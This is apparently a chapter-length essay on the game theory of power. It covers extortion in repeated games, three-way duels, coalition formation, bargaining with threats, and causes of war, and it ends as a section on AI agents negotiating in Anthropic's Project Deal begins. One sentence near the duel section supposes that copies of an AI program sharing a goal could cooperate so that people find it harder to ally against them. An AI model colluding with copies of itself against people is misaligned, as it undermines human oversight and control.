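Even in larger populations, extortion can help cooperation evolve. In a population of constant defectors, extortioners do exactly as well as the defectors, so they can become common by chance. Pavlov can then spread, which it can hardly do when nearly everyone always defects. Tit for Tat can help cooperation evolve in the same way.

Extortion also does well between two separate populations. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled hosts and the microbes living inside them, which played against each other but never among themselves, so the hosts could extort without meeting another extortioner. But once the microbes always cooperate, a host does even better by always defecting, which removes the microbes' reason to cooperate. Extortion lasted only if the hosts changed much more slowly than the microbes, in which case the hosts got more than 90% of the surplus on average. Adapting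 quickly helped the microbes at first but made them exploitable in the long run.

Extortioners who recognise each other are the remaining exception. Adami and Hintze studied players who use the controlling rule on outsiders but cooperate with anyone carrying the same mark. Against constant defectors, these players take over if they begin as more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also learn to cooperate among themselves, the threshold rises to 69%. Adami and Hintze expect any advantage to be short-lived, because outsiders can copy the mark. However, recognition is a form of capability, and the trained strategies in the 204-strategy tournament seem to do something similar by watching how an opponent plays.

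### People against extortionate programs

How well extortion works on people depends on whether they adapt to it or resist it. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds for money. Each student faced one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous, and was not told that the opponent was a computer. All four programs gave a selfish player reason to cooperate in every round. The strongly extortionate program used the same factor of 3 as Ann's rule.

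The two extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, as the theory predicts, but earned less than the two generous programs. The extortionate programs earned 19.2 and 20.8 cents a round, compared with 23.5 and 23.7 for the generous ones. People cooperated with extortionate programs 34% of the time and with generous programs 68% of the time. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program.

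Refusing to cooperate was a costly punishment, since a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the strong extortioner 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Some of the refusals may have been habit. People cooperated 81% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 22% of the time after a defection, and extortioners defect often. Sixty rounds may also have been too few for participants to discover that cooperating earned them more.

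In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested two of these explanations with 256 students. They used the same strong extortioner and its generous counterpart, but varied match length and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. The table shows which program earned more.

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
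| People not told it was a computer | Generous | Generous, by more |
| People told it was a computer | No clear difference | Extortionate |

When people knew and had 500 rounds, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points and the generous program 2.26. People cooperated at similar rates with both, 68% and 65%, but the extortioner gained more from each act of cooperation. In the last 60 rounds, its average reached 3.13, slightly more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

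Extending the match without telling people about the computer helped only the generous program, so time alone doesn't explain the difference between the two experiments. People had to know that they faced a machine and also have time to learn how it responded. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness from a machine. Another explanation, based on Press and Dyson's reasoning, is that holding out is pointless against a program that won't change its strategy. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, people might also give in to a human opponent they were sure would never relent, and might hold out against a machine they thought could change its strategy.

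In later experiments between people, reported in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that players tried to get more than their partners. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

An advantage in power makes extortion easier. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some groups had one member who could replace a partner. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't extort and 16.1 for the extortioners' partners. People chose whether to extort, so the extortioners may have differed from the others in other ways or met more compliant partners.

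Rewards for coming out ahead can have a similar effect. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less than generous ones until the experimenters added a €10 bonus for the player who finished ahead.

### Groups sorted by intelligence

The programs in these experiments followed fixed rules, so the experiments don't show how more intelligent people would choose to play. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos gave people an intelligence test, divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, and had the members of each group play repeated games with one another.

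In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, groups with higher and lower intelligence scores began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then became nearly universal in the higher-scoring groups, while the lower-scoring groups cooperated much less and so earned less. Intelligence mattered most in games where players had to weigh an immediate gain against a later loss. The difference between the groups disappeared when another round was less likely, because cooperation then had less future benefit. The more intelligent players therefore cooperated when it benefited them, not simply because they were kinder.

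In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), the same three economists compared groups separated by intelligence score with mixed groups. Mixing raised cooperation and earnings overall. Lower-scoring players gained substantially compared with playing only among themselves, while higher-scoring players lost a smaller amount.

The higher-scoring players also became less forgiving in mixed groups. Proto and colleagues attribute this to mistakes by people with weaker working memory, who more often fail to carry out the strategy they intended. A player who expects many unprovoked defections has reason to punish them sooner.

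## Three or more players: alliances against the strongest

In the games so far, players met in pairs, even when they belonged to a large population. When three or more meet at once, the weaker ones can team up against the strongest, so a reputation for strength can be dangerous.

### A three-way duel

Ann, Bob and Carl fight a duel with pistols. Ann hits her target every time, Bob 80% of the time and Carl 50% of the time. Everyone knows this, and each wants to be the only survivor. They all fire at once, round after round, and each aims at the more dangerous of the remaining rivals.

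In the first round, Ann kills Bob, while Bob and Carl both shoot at Ann. She survives only if both miss, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Nobody aims at Carl, so 90% of the time he is the only one left. Otherwise he faces Ann in a second round, where she kills him and he has an even chance of killing her too. Carl is therefore the sole survivor 90% of the time, Ann 5% of the time and Bob never. In the remaining 5% of cases, everyone dies.

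Neither man could outlive Ann in a one-on-one duel. But with all three present, she can't save herself by choosing another target. If she shot Carl first, she would have to face Bob in the second round, and her chance of survival would fall to 2%.

The result depends on three assumptions: nobody makes a deal, nobody can shoot first, and nobody can hide their skill. The table shows what happens when an assumption fails.

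| Change | Ann alone survives | Bob alone survives | Carl alone survives | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 90% | 5% |
| Ann and Bob agree to shoot Carl first | 10% | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Ann gets one shot before the others | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| The men believe Ann is the worst shot | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Ann gains most by hiding her skill, because the men then shoot at each other. The deal helps both Ann and Bob, but each has a reason to break it. If only Ann breaks it, by shooting Bob, her chance rises to 45%. If only Bob breaks it, by shooting at Ann, his rises to 90%. Their situation is much like a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

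Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* analyses a version in which the players fire one at a time, in random order. With the same accuracies, Ann wins 29.0% of the time, Bob 34.8% and Carl 36.2%, so Carl, the worst shot, is still narrowly the favourite. If Ann and Bob both aim at Carl first, their chances rise to 43.4% and 48.1%, and Carl's chance falls to 8.5%.

Other accuracies can give a different favourite. Amengual and Toral found that a player who never misses is the favourite for a wider range of her rivals' accuracies than either rival is. They also found that the best shots win the most duels in a league where every possible trio plays and accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. But in four-way duels, players with an accuracy of only about 45% win most often, and this figure falls as more players join.

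A weak player may do better still by staying out of the fight. Suppose Carl, Bob and Ann fire in that order, repeatedly. Carl survives 33% of the time if he aims his first shot at Ann and 54% if he misses on purpose. Missing guarantees him the first shot at whichever of the other two survives. *Truels and strategies for survival* (Dorraki, Allison and Abbott, 2019) simulated this kind of duel for many accuracies. Deliberate misses greatly widened the range of accuracies in which the worst shot was the most likely to survive.

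### Caplow's theory of coalitions

The duellists who both shoot at Ann don't need to cooperate or even talk. In 1956, the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory of when two members of a trio will form an actual coalition. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) lists his assumptions. Caplow assumed that a stronger member can control a weaker one and will try to, that everyone wants to control as many others as possible, and that allies' strengths add up. He also assumed that trying to force someone into a bad alliance would provoke a better one in opposition.

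Caplow predicted that if the members have strengths of 3, 2 and 2, the weaker two will ally with each other. Together they outweigh the strongest, and they are equals within the alliance, whereas either would be the junior partner if it joined the strongest. For strengths of 4, 3 and 2, he expected the weakest to ally with one of the others, since the middle member has no reason to accept control by the strongest. For strengths of 3, 1 and 1, he expected no alliance, because the weaker two can't match the strongest even together.

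*Temporary Coalitions in the Process of Coalition Formation* (Preston, 1964) describes a board game that W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff used to test these predictions. Three players raced counters along a track, and each moved by the number on a die multiplied by their own strength. The strongest would always win if everyone played alone, but any two players could combine their strengths and share the prize. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) reports that in games of this kind with strengths of 3, 2 and 2, the strongest player joined a coalition only 28.9% of the time, compared with about 86% for each of the other two.

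Game theory gives a different prediction for strengths of 4, 3 and 2. Any two players can beat the third, so all three have equal bargaining power and each should be in a coalition two-thirds of the time. Preston reports that Harold Kelley and John Arrowood had groups play 20 games with these strengths, and the later games came closer to this prediction. Some of the early bias against the strongest player may have come from inexperience.

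Inexperience does not seem to be the only cause, however. Wissink and colleagues found the same bias in a laboratory and on two online platforms, using a game that the strongest player could not win alone. They traced it to the belief that a fair share is proportional to strength. By that standard, a player with strength 3 gets $60 of a $100 prize by joining the player with strength 2, but only $43 by joining the one with strength 4. Strong players asked for more, and weak players expected them to. A strong player could presumably be left out less often by asking for less.

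Whether the others leave out the strongest player also depends on whether they accept that player's claim to a larger share. In *Strength-is-weakness*, Wissink, Cantiani and colleagues (2023) studied 915 groups of three. The others left out the strongest player less often when that player had earned the extra strength, or when the extra strength increased the prize, than when it came from luck.

### Survival of the weakest

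Weakness can also help in populations where nobody chooses a target. Suppose three species compete as in rock-paper-scissors, where each replaces one rival when they meet and is replaced by the other. In *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest*, Frean and Abraham (2001) found that making one species less competitive increases its population.

If all three species replace their victims at the same rate, the balanced population has a third of each. If rock becomes half as good at replacing scissors, the balance shifts to 40% rock, 40% scissors and 20% paper. Rock leaves more scissors alive, and they reduce the amount of paper, the only species that replaces rock. Frean and Abraham also found that evolution works against the species as a whole, because the most competitive individuals spread within a species and make it less common.

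In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates two of the three species. *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* (Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2008) found that the species that replaces its victim most slowly usually survives if the population exceeds about 100, and almost always does if the population is very large. In populations below about 20, the most likely survivor is the species that gets into the fewest contests. *Survival behavior in the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (2017) reports that both rules fail when there are more than three species.

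Liao, Miano and colleagues built such a cycle from three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* (*Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, 2020). Each strain produced a toxin that killed one of the others. In separate pairings, the strongest strain eliminated its competitor in under five days, while the weakest took seven days to do the same. When all three grew together, the weakest took over on most plates, though on one plate all three survived for the full 30 days.

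The weakest strain might have won because the strain it killed was the strongest, so the researchers swapped the strains' immunities to reverse the cycle. The weakest still won. It killed its victim so slowly that the victim had time to wipe out the third strain, which was the one that could kill the weakest.

Their computer simulations gave more mixed results. The middle strain usually won if its toxin was nearly as weak as the weakest strain's. The strongest strain won only when it started at the centre of concentric rings, with the strain it could beat separating it from the strain that could beat it. These effects would not help the weaker species against a competitor that beat both of them, because the three would not form a cycle.

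### Bullies among foragers and in offices

People can deliberately combine against a bully. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that many forager bands have a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the rank and file jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. They begin with criticism and ridicule. If these fail, they may ignore the person's orders, move away, expel the offender or, in extreme cases, kill him. On this account, foragers desire power but stay fairly equal because they work at it.

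The primatologist Richard Wrangham went further, arguing that language let men plan the killing of a tyrant at little risk to themselves, and that many generations of such killings made humans less hot-tempered. Critics question whether executions were common enough to have had this effect, and whether the changes in human skulls that he cites are reliable signs of tameness. Others think friendly people did better because they cooperated more, which would not require any killing. Even if Wrangham is right, the killings would have reduced impulsive aggression but left people capable of planned aggression, which the executioners used.

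Modern workplaces provide better data. In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) report two studies, of 457 and 214 former students at American universities. They had taken personality tests as students, and the researchers measured their power at work about 14 years later. The measures included influence over decisions, rank and, in the first study, control over subordinates.

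Disagreeable people gained neither more nor less power than others. In each study, a person one standard deviation more extraverted than another had about a quarter of a standard deviation more power. For disagreeableness, the differences were 0.05 and 0.02 standard deviations, and neither differed reliably from zero. Disagreeableness didn't help even in organisations with a combative culture, and moderately disagreeable people did no better than very disagreeable ones.

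In the second study, 540 coworkers also rated the participants' behaviour. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with more power, but they were also less generous and caring, which was associated with less power. The two effects were of similar size and cancelled out. Political behaviour, such as building alliances with influential people, had the strongest correlation with power (0.49, compared with 0.21 for intimidation). Cameron Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that alliances are important to power in all areas of life, and that disagreeable politicians might have difficulty keeping them. The studies did not test this in politics.

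The researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, so power may have caused some of the behaviour. Disagreeableness also differs from ruthlessness as defined earlier. A combative person may pick quarrels that gain them nothing, while a capable and ruthless person could be generous when that was useful. These workplaces also didn't restrain bullies as Boehm's foragers do, since unpleasant people reached powerful positions as often as pleasant ones.

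### How the strongest can avoid an opposing alliance

Potential allies have to notice the threat in time, communicate, and agree on who the threat is. A capable player can interfere with each of these steps. Dorraki and colleagues mention an argument from legal studies that the strongest party in a dispute over legislation may hire lobbyists and buy advertisements to present itself as a victim.

Players may also want to ally with the strongest. In Preston's experiment, 40 groups of three each played 30 rounds of the board game, and players could break coalitions during a game. Those who joined the weaker of their two opponents scored higher, but most players began by choosing the stronger one. Players told to compete hard kept choosing the stronger opponent.

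Even when the weaker parties clearly see the danger from the strongest, they may fear each other more. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) describes a model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin in which the stronger side always wins. Suppose three rulers have strengths of 4, 3 and 2. The weaker two could together remove the strongest, but the ruler with strength 3 would then remove the weakest. The weakest foresees this and refuses to join. Caplow expected the weakest to join an alliance in this case, because he didn't consider what the winners would do next.

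Polborn and Polborn add chance to the model. In one version, each side's probability of winning is proportional to the square of its strength. In peace, the same three rulers divide the benefits of power in proportion to their strengths, so they get 44%, 33% and 22%. If the two weaker rulers attacked the strongest, they would win 61% of the time and then fight each other. The weakest would average only 19%, less than the 22% it gets in peace, so it again refuses to join the attack.

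The strongest, however, gains by attacking the middle ruler. The weakest averages 24% if it stays out of that fight and 19% if it helps the middle ruler, so it stays out. The strongest then fights its rivals one at a time and averages 51%. If the three are closer in strength, at 36, 34 and 30, both weaker rulers gain by attacking the strongest together.

Joseph Stalin rose in a similar way, as Polborn and Polborn recount. After Lenin died in 1924, seven men shared the Soviet leadership. Stalin joined Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, who seemed the likely successor. He then used Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky to remove Zinoviev and Kamenev, while Trotsky stood aside, and later turned on his three new allies too. Few observers in 1924 would have picked Stalin as the most powerful of the seven. He succeeded by being ruthless towards one group at a time while others still thought him a useful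 ally.

Distrust does not always weaken an alliance that has already formed. In Niou and Zeigler's model in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, allies who are also rivals put more resources into the fight and rely less on each other to fight, so they are more likely to win.

Finally, the strongest party may have several members that cooperate. Suppose Ann's twin joins the duel, shoots as well as she does, and each twin counts the other's survival as a win. The twins kill both men in the first round. The men do best by aiming at different twins, but they kill both twins only 40% of the time. A reliable partner therefore raises the chance that Ann's side wins from 5% to at least 60%. Copies of a computer program might cooperate like this if they shared a goal, which would make it harder for people to ally against them.

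Amengual and Toral simulated a similar contest with 2,500 duellists on a grid, divided into three groups with the same accuracies as Ann, Bob and Carl. Members of the same group never shot each other. In one run with random firing order, the perfect shots began as 30% of the players and eventually eliminated both other groups. In another, the worst shots fired first in each duel, and their group won.

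## When an advantage in power decides the outcome

Common interests may give little protection to a weaker party that has to face a stronger one alone. Both may want to avoid a fight and may gain from a deal, but they still have to settle who gives way and how to divide the gains. The stronger side may also gain more by taking what the weaker one has than from a deal.

### Hawk-Dove between unequal fighters

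In the earlier games of Hawk-Dove, both players fought equally well. Suppose instead that Ann beats Bob with probability *x*, the prize is worth 4 and an injury is worth −10. If Bob fights back, fighting gives Ann an average of 4*x* − 10(1 − *x*) = 14*x* − 10, while yielding gives her 0. So if *x* is above 10/14, or about 71%, she does better by fighting even if Bob is certain to fight back. Fighting is also her best response if he yields, so it is her best choice whatever he does. For a prize worth *V* and an injury worth −*C*, the threshold is *C*/(*V* + *C*).

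The table shows the payoffs when Ann wins 80% of fights, with hers first.

| | Bob fights | Bob yields |
|---|---|---|
| Ann fights | 1.2, −7.2 | 4, 0 |
| Ann yields | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

Bob can see that Ann will fight, so he yields and gets nothing. This is the only equilibrium. They still have a common interest in avoiding a fight, because it would lower their combined payoff from 4 to −6.

Committing irreversibly to fight no longer helps Bob either, because Ann wins 80% of fights and will fight him anyway. If she won only 60%, she would yield, since she would lose 1.6 on average by fighting.

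Maynard Smith and Parker found the same threshold for animals. Below it, two conventions are stable. In the "common-sense" one, the weaker animal yields to the stronger, and in the "paradoxical" one, the stronger yields to the weaker. Above it, the paradoxical convention is no longer stable. They doubted that the paradoxical convention would be common in nature even below the threshold, because the animals would have to be certain which was larger, and size would have to be a poor predictor of who would win.

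The weaker side is better protected when injuries are more serious. If an injury lowered Ann's payoff by 100, she would need to win 96% of fights before fighting was always her best choice. If it lowered her payoff by only 4, she would need to win just over half.

Unequal contests also tend to be short. Maynard Smith and Parker imagine two rams that butt heads for a prize worth 10 points, where losing successive rounds takes away 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points. If the stronger ram wins every round, the loser of the first round gives up immediately. If it wins 70% of rounds, each ram is willing to continue until it loses the third. If they are evenly matched, 72% of rams are willing to continue until they lose the fourth. So when there is no fighting, it may be only because the weaker party has stopped resisting.

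A weak animal may be able to bluff, for example with a mane that makes it look bigger. Others could evolve the ability to see through the bluff, but that ability also harms them, partly by leading them into evenly matched fights they would otherwise have avoided. In one version of the model, the ability spreads only if the harm from an injury is less than twice the value of the prize, so the bluff would survive if the harm were 10 and the prize were worth 4.

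### Dividing the gains

Hawk-Dove gives the players only two choices. Suppose Ann and Bob can instead negotiate over how to divide something worth 100. If they fought over it, Ann would win 80% of the time, and the fight would do damage worth 20 to her and 10 to Bob. She would average 60 and he would average 10. These are their disagreement points, what each gets if they make no deal. By agreeing, they avoid the 30 in damage.

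Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* treats bargaining as a non-zero-sum game and derives a solution from a few general assumptions. The solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, as in the example of the two AGIs that disagreed about fairness. If Ann gets *a*, that product is (*a* − 60)(90 − *a*), which is largest when *a* is 75, leaving Bob with 25. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the other definition of fairness in that example, gives the same answer here.

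Each of them gains 15 compared with fighting, so they share the savings equally. Ann still gets three times as much as Bob, because without a deal she would do much better than he would. When the total is 100, her share is 50 plus half the difference between their disagreement points.

| Change | Disagreement points | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 and 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Ann's chance of winning rises to 90% | 70 and 0 | 85 | 15 |
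| Ann can make a fight cost Bob 10 more | 60 and 0 | 80 | 20 |
| The same threat would also cost Ann 4 | 56 and 0 | 78 | 22 |
| Bob finds an alternative worth 30 | 60 and 30 | 65 | 35 |

Capability can help Ann by improving her own alternative to a deal or by worsening Bob's. Ruthlessness helps with the second. Ann benefits even from a threat that would hurt them both, as long as it would hurt Bob more.

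*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's solution to situations involving threats. In this example, only the difference between the disagreement points affects the division, so any threat that raises Ann's share lowers Bob's by the same amount. Choosing threats is therefore a zero-sum game in which skill helps much as it does in chess, although the bargaining itself is not zero-sum. But Bob must still believe that Ann would carry out a threat that leaves her 4 worse off than an ordinary fight would.

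Rasmusen describes a reason for more equal divisions. In his model, being tough wins a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. Whoever has the larger share loses more from a breakdown, so has less reason to be tough, which leads to an even split. This reasoning holds if a breakdown leaves both sides with nothing. In the example above, however, Ann and Bob would each lose 15 in a breakdown, she from her 75 and he from his 25, so her larger share gives her no extra reason to hold back.

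Power affected the terms of many peaceful land sales in American history. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) studied treaties between the United States government and American Indians and concluded that the government used its superior military strength to lower the prices it paid for their land.

### The paradox of power

A weaker party can respond by putting more effort into becoming strong. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that poorer or smaller contenders often gain ground on richer or larger ones because they have more reason to fight and so devote a greater share of their resources to it.

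Models of this kind use a contest function, which converts each side's effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. A common version is

Ann's share = *A*<sup>*m*</sup> / (*A*<sup>*m*</sup> + *B*<sup>*m*</sup>),

where *A* and *B* are what Ann and Bob spend on weapons and *m* measures how decisive an advantage is. If Ann spends twice as much as Bob, she gets 67% when *m* is 1, 80% when it is 2 and 94% when it is 4.

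*Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005) describes a simple model in which each side divides its resources between weapons and useful goods. The contest function determines how they share all the goods. Suppose Ann starts with 80 units of resources and Bob with 20, and each unit can produce one unit of weapons or goods. The table shows the equilibrium for three values of *m*.

| *m* | Ann's weapons | Bob's weapons | Goods produced | Ann gets | Bob gets |
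|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7 | 20 | 55.3 | 30.6 | 24.7 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 20 | 49.7 | 34.6 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 20 | 49.4 | 41.8 | 7.6 |

Bob puts everything into weapons because he can gain more by taking some of Ann's output than by producing goods himself. When *m* is 1, he ends up with more than the 20 he could have produced in peace. When *m* is 2, he gets less than 20, but his share of the total rises from 20% to 30%. When *m* is 4, Ann's share rises from 80% to 85%, but she gets only about half of what she would have had if neither side had armed. Hirshleifer likewise found that the richer side improves its relative position only if conflict is decisive enough.

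Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the paradox in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people, and the results supported it.

In this model, whether capability increases a side's power depends on what that side is good at. A side that is better at producing goods gives up more of them for each weapon it makes, so it makes fewer weapons. If Ann is four times as productive as Bob and *m* is 1, she makes half as many weapons as he does and gets a third of the goods, provided neither side runs out of resources. Skaperdas mentions the peoples of Central Asia who repeatedly conquered more productive states, but he warns that productivity and power are not always opposed.

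If Ann is instead four times as good at making weapons, the same calculation gives her two-thirds of the goods. If she is four times as good at both, she gets half. Being four times as good at everything has the same effect as having four times the resources, and in this model extra resources don't increase a side's share until the other side runs out, as Bob has in the table.

The paradox depends on some of the model's simplifications. Skaperdas notes that resources generally do bring power if the sides dislike risk or produce different kinds of goods. The paradox also depends on the form of the contest function. In the version above, only the ratio of spending counts, so spending 10 against 5 has the same effect as 100 against 50. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares this with a version in which the difference counts, so 10 against 5 has the same effect as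 100 against 95. In that version, a side with no weapons still has some chance against an armed one, and may prefer not to resist. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) finds that such a contest has a single equilibrium, which may be peace, submission, insurgency or war.

Rules for settling disputes can reduce the influence of power. Suppose two equal sides divide 100 units according to their chances in a war, and *m* is 1. Each spends 25 on weapons and ends up with 25. If a war would destroy 40 of the units, and the sides agree to share those 40 equally and let power determine only the division of the other 60, each spends 15 and ends up with 35. A weaker side with a 20% chance of winning would get 32 units under this rule instead of 20, before subtracting its weapons spending. Skaperdas concludes that norms against threats can have real effects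 even when no authority enforces them.

### When taking is cheaper than trading

In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer distinguishes between making a living by producing and exchanging things, which increases total wealth, and by taking what others have, which redistributes existing wealth and wastes some of it in the struggle. The theory of comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain from exchange even when one of them is better at producing everything.

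Suppose that in an hour Ann can make 10 tools or 10 loaves of bread, while Bob can make 1 tool or 3 loaves. Ann gives up one loaf for each tool she makes, while Bob gives up three. If Ann trades Bob 10 tools for 20 loaves, she gains 10 loaves, because she could have baked only 10 in the hour she spent making the tools. Bob also gains 10, because he can bake 30 loaves in the ten hours he would have needed to make the tools himself.

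This compares trading with having no dealings at all. But Ann may also be able to take Bob's field and use it herself. If *T* is her gain from trade, *S* is the value to her of Bob's resources and *K* is the cost of taking and holding them, she does better by trading only if

*T* > *S* − *K*.

Suppose trade is worth 10 loaves a day to Ann and the field would be worth 40. If taking and guarding the field would use up the equivalent of 35 loaves a day, she would keep only 5, so she trades. If it would use up 20, she would keep 20, so she takes the field. Bob's comparative advantage is the same in both cases.

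Bob may be able to save himself by offering better terms. If he works ten hours a day and needs 10 of his 30 loaves to live on, he can pay Ann up to 20 a day, which equals what she would get by taking the field at a cost of 20. If that cost falls to 15, she would get 25, more than he can pay. He could hand over the field peacefully, which would save Ann the cost of a fight, but he would still lose his living.

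Greater capability may make Ann's trade with Bob more valuable, but it may also help her find better uses for his field and easier ways to take it. Her income from trade can't exceed what Bob can pay, which may not grow much unless she makes him more productive too, whereas her income from his field wouldn't be limited by what he can pay.

Trade can also make resources more tempting to seize. Skaperdas describes models in which access to world markets raises the value of a disputed resource such as oil. The rivals then spend more on defence, and if the extra spending exceeds their gains from trade, they would have been better off not trading.

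Alliances can protect Bob because retaliation by third parties adds to the losses that seizure brings. It also matters who bears those losses. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, applied this reasoning to land conflicts between white settlers and American Indians. According to a summary in The American Conservative, they argued that violence became more likely when fighting was easier, and bargaining became more likely when negotiation was easier, for example when other tribes recognised a tribe's claim to its land.

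In John Tierney's account, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties with Indians far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Settlers who wanted land then usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The United States established a standing army during the Mexican War of the 1840s, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. A standing army shifts much of the cost of war from settlers to other people, even if it doesn't reduce the total. The timing fits this explanation, but the number of settlers also grew in those decades, which would have increased the demand for land.

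### How a shift in power can wreck a bargain

Because fighting is costly, there is usually a deal that both sides would prefer to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two states dividing $100. Either can start a war in which the winner takes the full amount. War would cost each state $20, and each has an even chance of winning. Each therefore expects $30 from war, so both would be better off with any division that gives each more than $30. If one state is stronger, the acceptable divisions move in its favour, but they don't disappear. An advantage in power therefore explains who gets more, but not why the two sides would fight.

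Fearon thinks rational states fail to reach such deals for two main reasons. One is that they can't always reveal what they know. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew much more than Russia's about the strength of both sides in the region. Russia refused to compromise, partly because it expected Japan to back down. Japan couldn't just announce its strength, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plan of attack could have ruined the plan. Japan's superior knowledge helped it prepare for war but didn't help it get a settlement.

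The other reason is that one side may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. Suppose Ann and Bob divide 100 units a year for ten years. Either can start a war at any time. Both would lose 50 units once in the war, and the winner would take everything from then on. Ann has a 30% chance of winning a war this year but a 90% chance from next year on.

If Bob attacks now, he expects 650 units (70% of 1,000, minus 50), and Ann expects 250. Both would prefer a deal that gives him 70 units a year and her 30. But next year Bob could expect only 40 units from a war over the remaining 900, so he would accept an offer from Ann of just 40 units in total for the remaining nine years. Even if she gave him all 100 units this year, he would end up with only 140 by waiting, so he attacks now. With these numbers, Bob would wait only if Ann's chance of winning would rise no higher than one in three.

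Bob attacks because, in Fearon's words, the declining side "fears the peace it will have to accept", not because he thinks Ann will attack him later. Ann would also be better off if he believed her promise, since she would get 300 units instead of 250. A reputation for keeping promises would therefore be valuable to her, because Bob would attack if he expected her to take whatever she could get.

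Ann could also avoid the attack by limiting her growth or sharing its benefits. Fearon cites the European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too.

Fearon thinks fear of a shift in power influenced Germany's decisions in 1914, when its leaders worried about Russia's growing army. He doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made Germany more willing to risk one. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to develop superintelligent AI.

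A concession can shift the balance of power. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use the islands to demand more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

An advantage in striking first can also make every deal unstable. In Fearon's example with $100, suppose that whichever side attacks first wins 75% of the time. Each side would then expect $55 from a surprise attack, after the $20 cost of fighting, and no division of the $100 gives both sides that much. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't solve the problem if the loser is permanently eliminated, because a player using Tit for Tat has to survive the first defection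 to retaliate.

Caring more about the future can even make war more attractive. Skaperdas gives an example in which two equal sides divide 100 units in each of two periods, and each has to spend 20 per period on weapons. If they settle, each gets 30 per period. A war in the first period destroys 20 units, which reduces each side's average for that period to 20. But it also eliminates the loser, so the winner gets all 100 units in the second period and needs no weapons. Each side therefore averages 50 in that period instead of 30. War gives each side an average of 10 fewer units now and 20 more later, so both prefer it if they value a later unit at more than half a current one. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same patience would have helped them cooperate.

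## Do more capable language models get more from others?

The bargaining formulas in the previous section show how skill could increase a negotiator's share, but not how much it does in practice. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make this easier to test because researchers can replace a weaker model with a stronger one and leave the goods, the people and the instructions unchanged. Most of these experiments measure how the two sides divide the gains from a deal, and a few also measure how large those gains are.

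### Buying and selling through Claude

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the company's employees traded their belongings through AI agents in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents advertised goods, haggled and closed deals in ordinary English on the office messaging system, and the employees couldn't intervene.

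Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent was equally likely to use Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know about this difference. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people exchanged the goods after their agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

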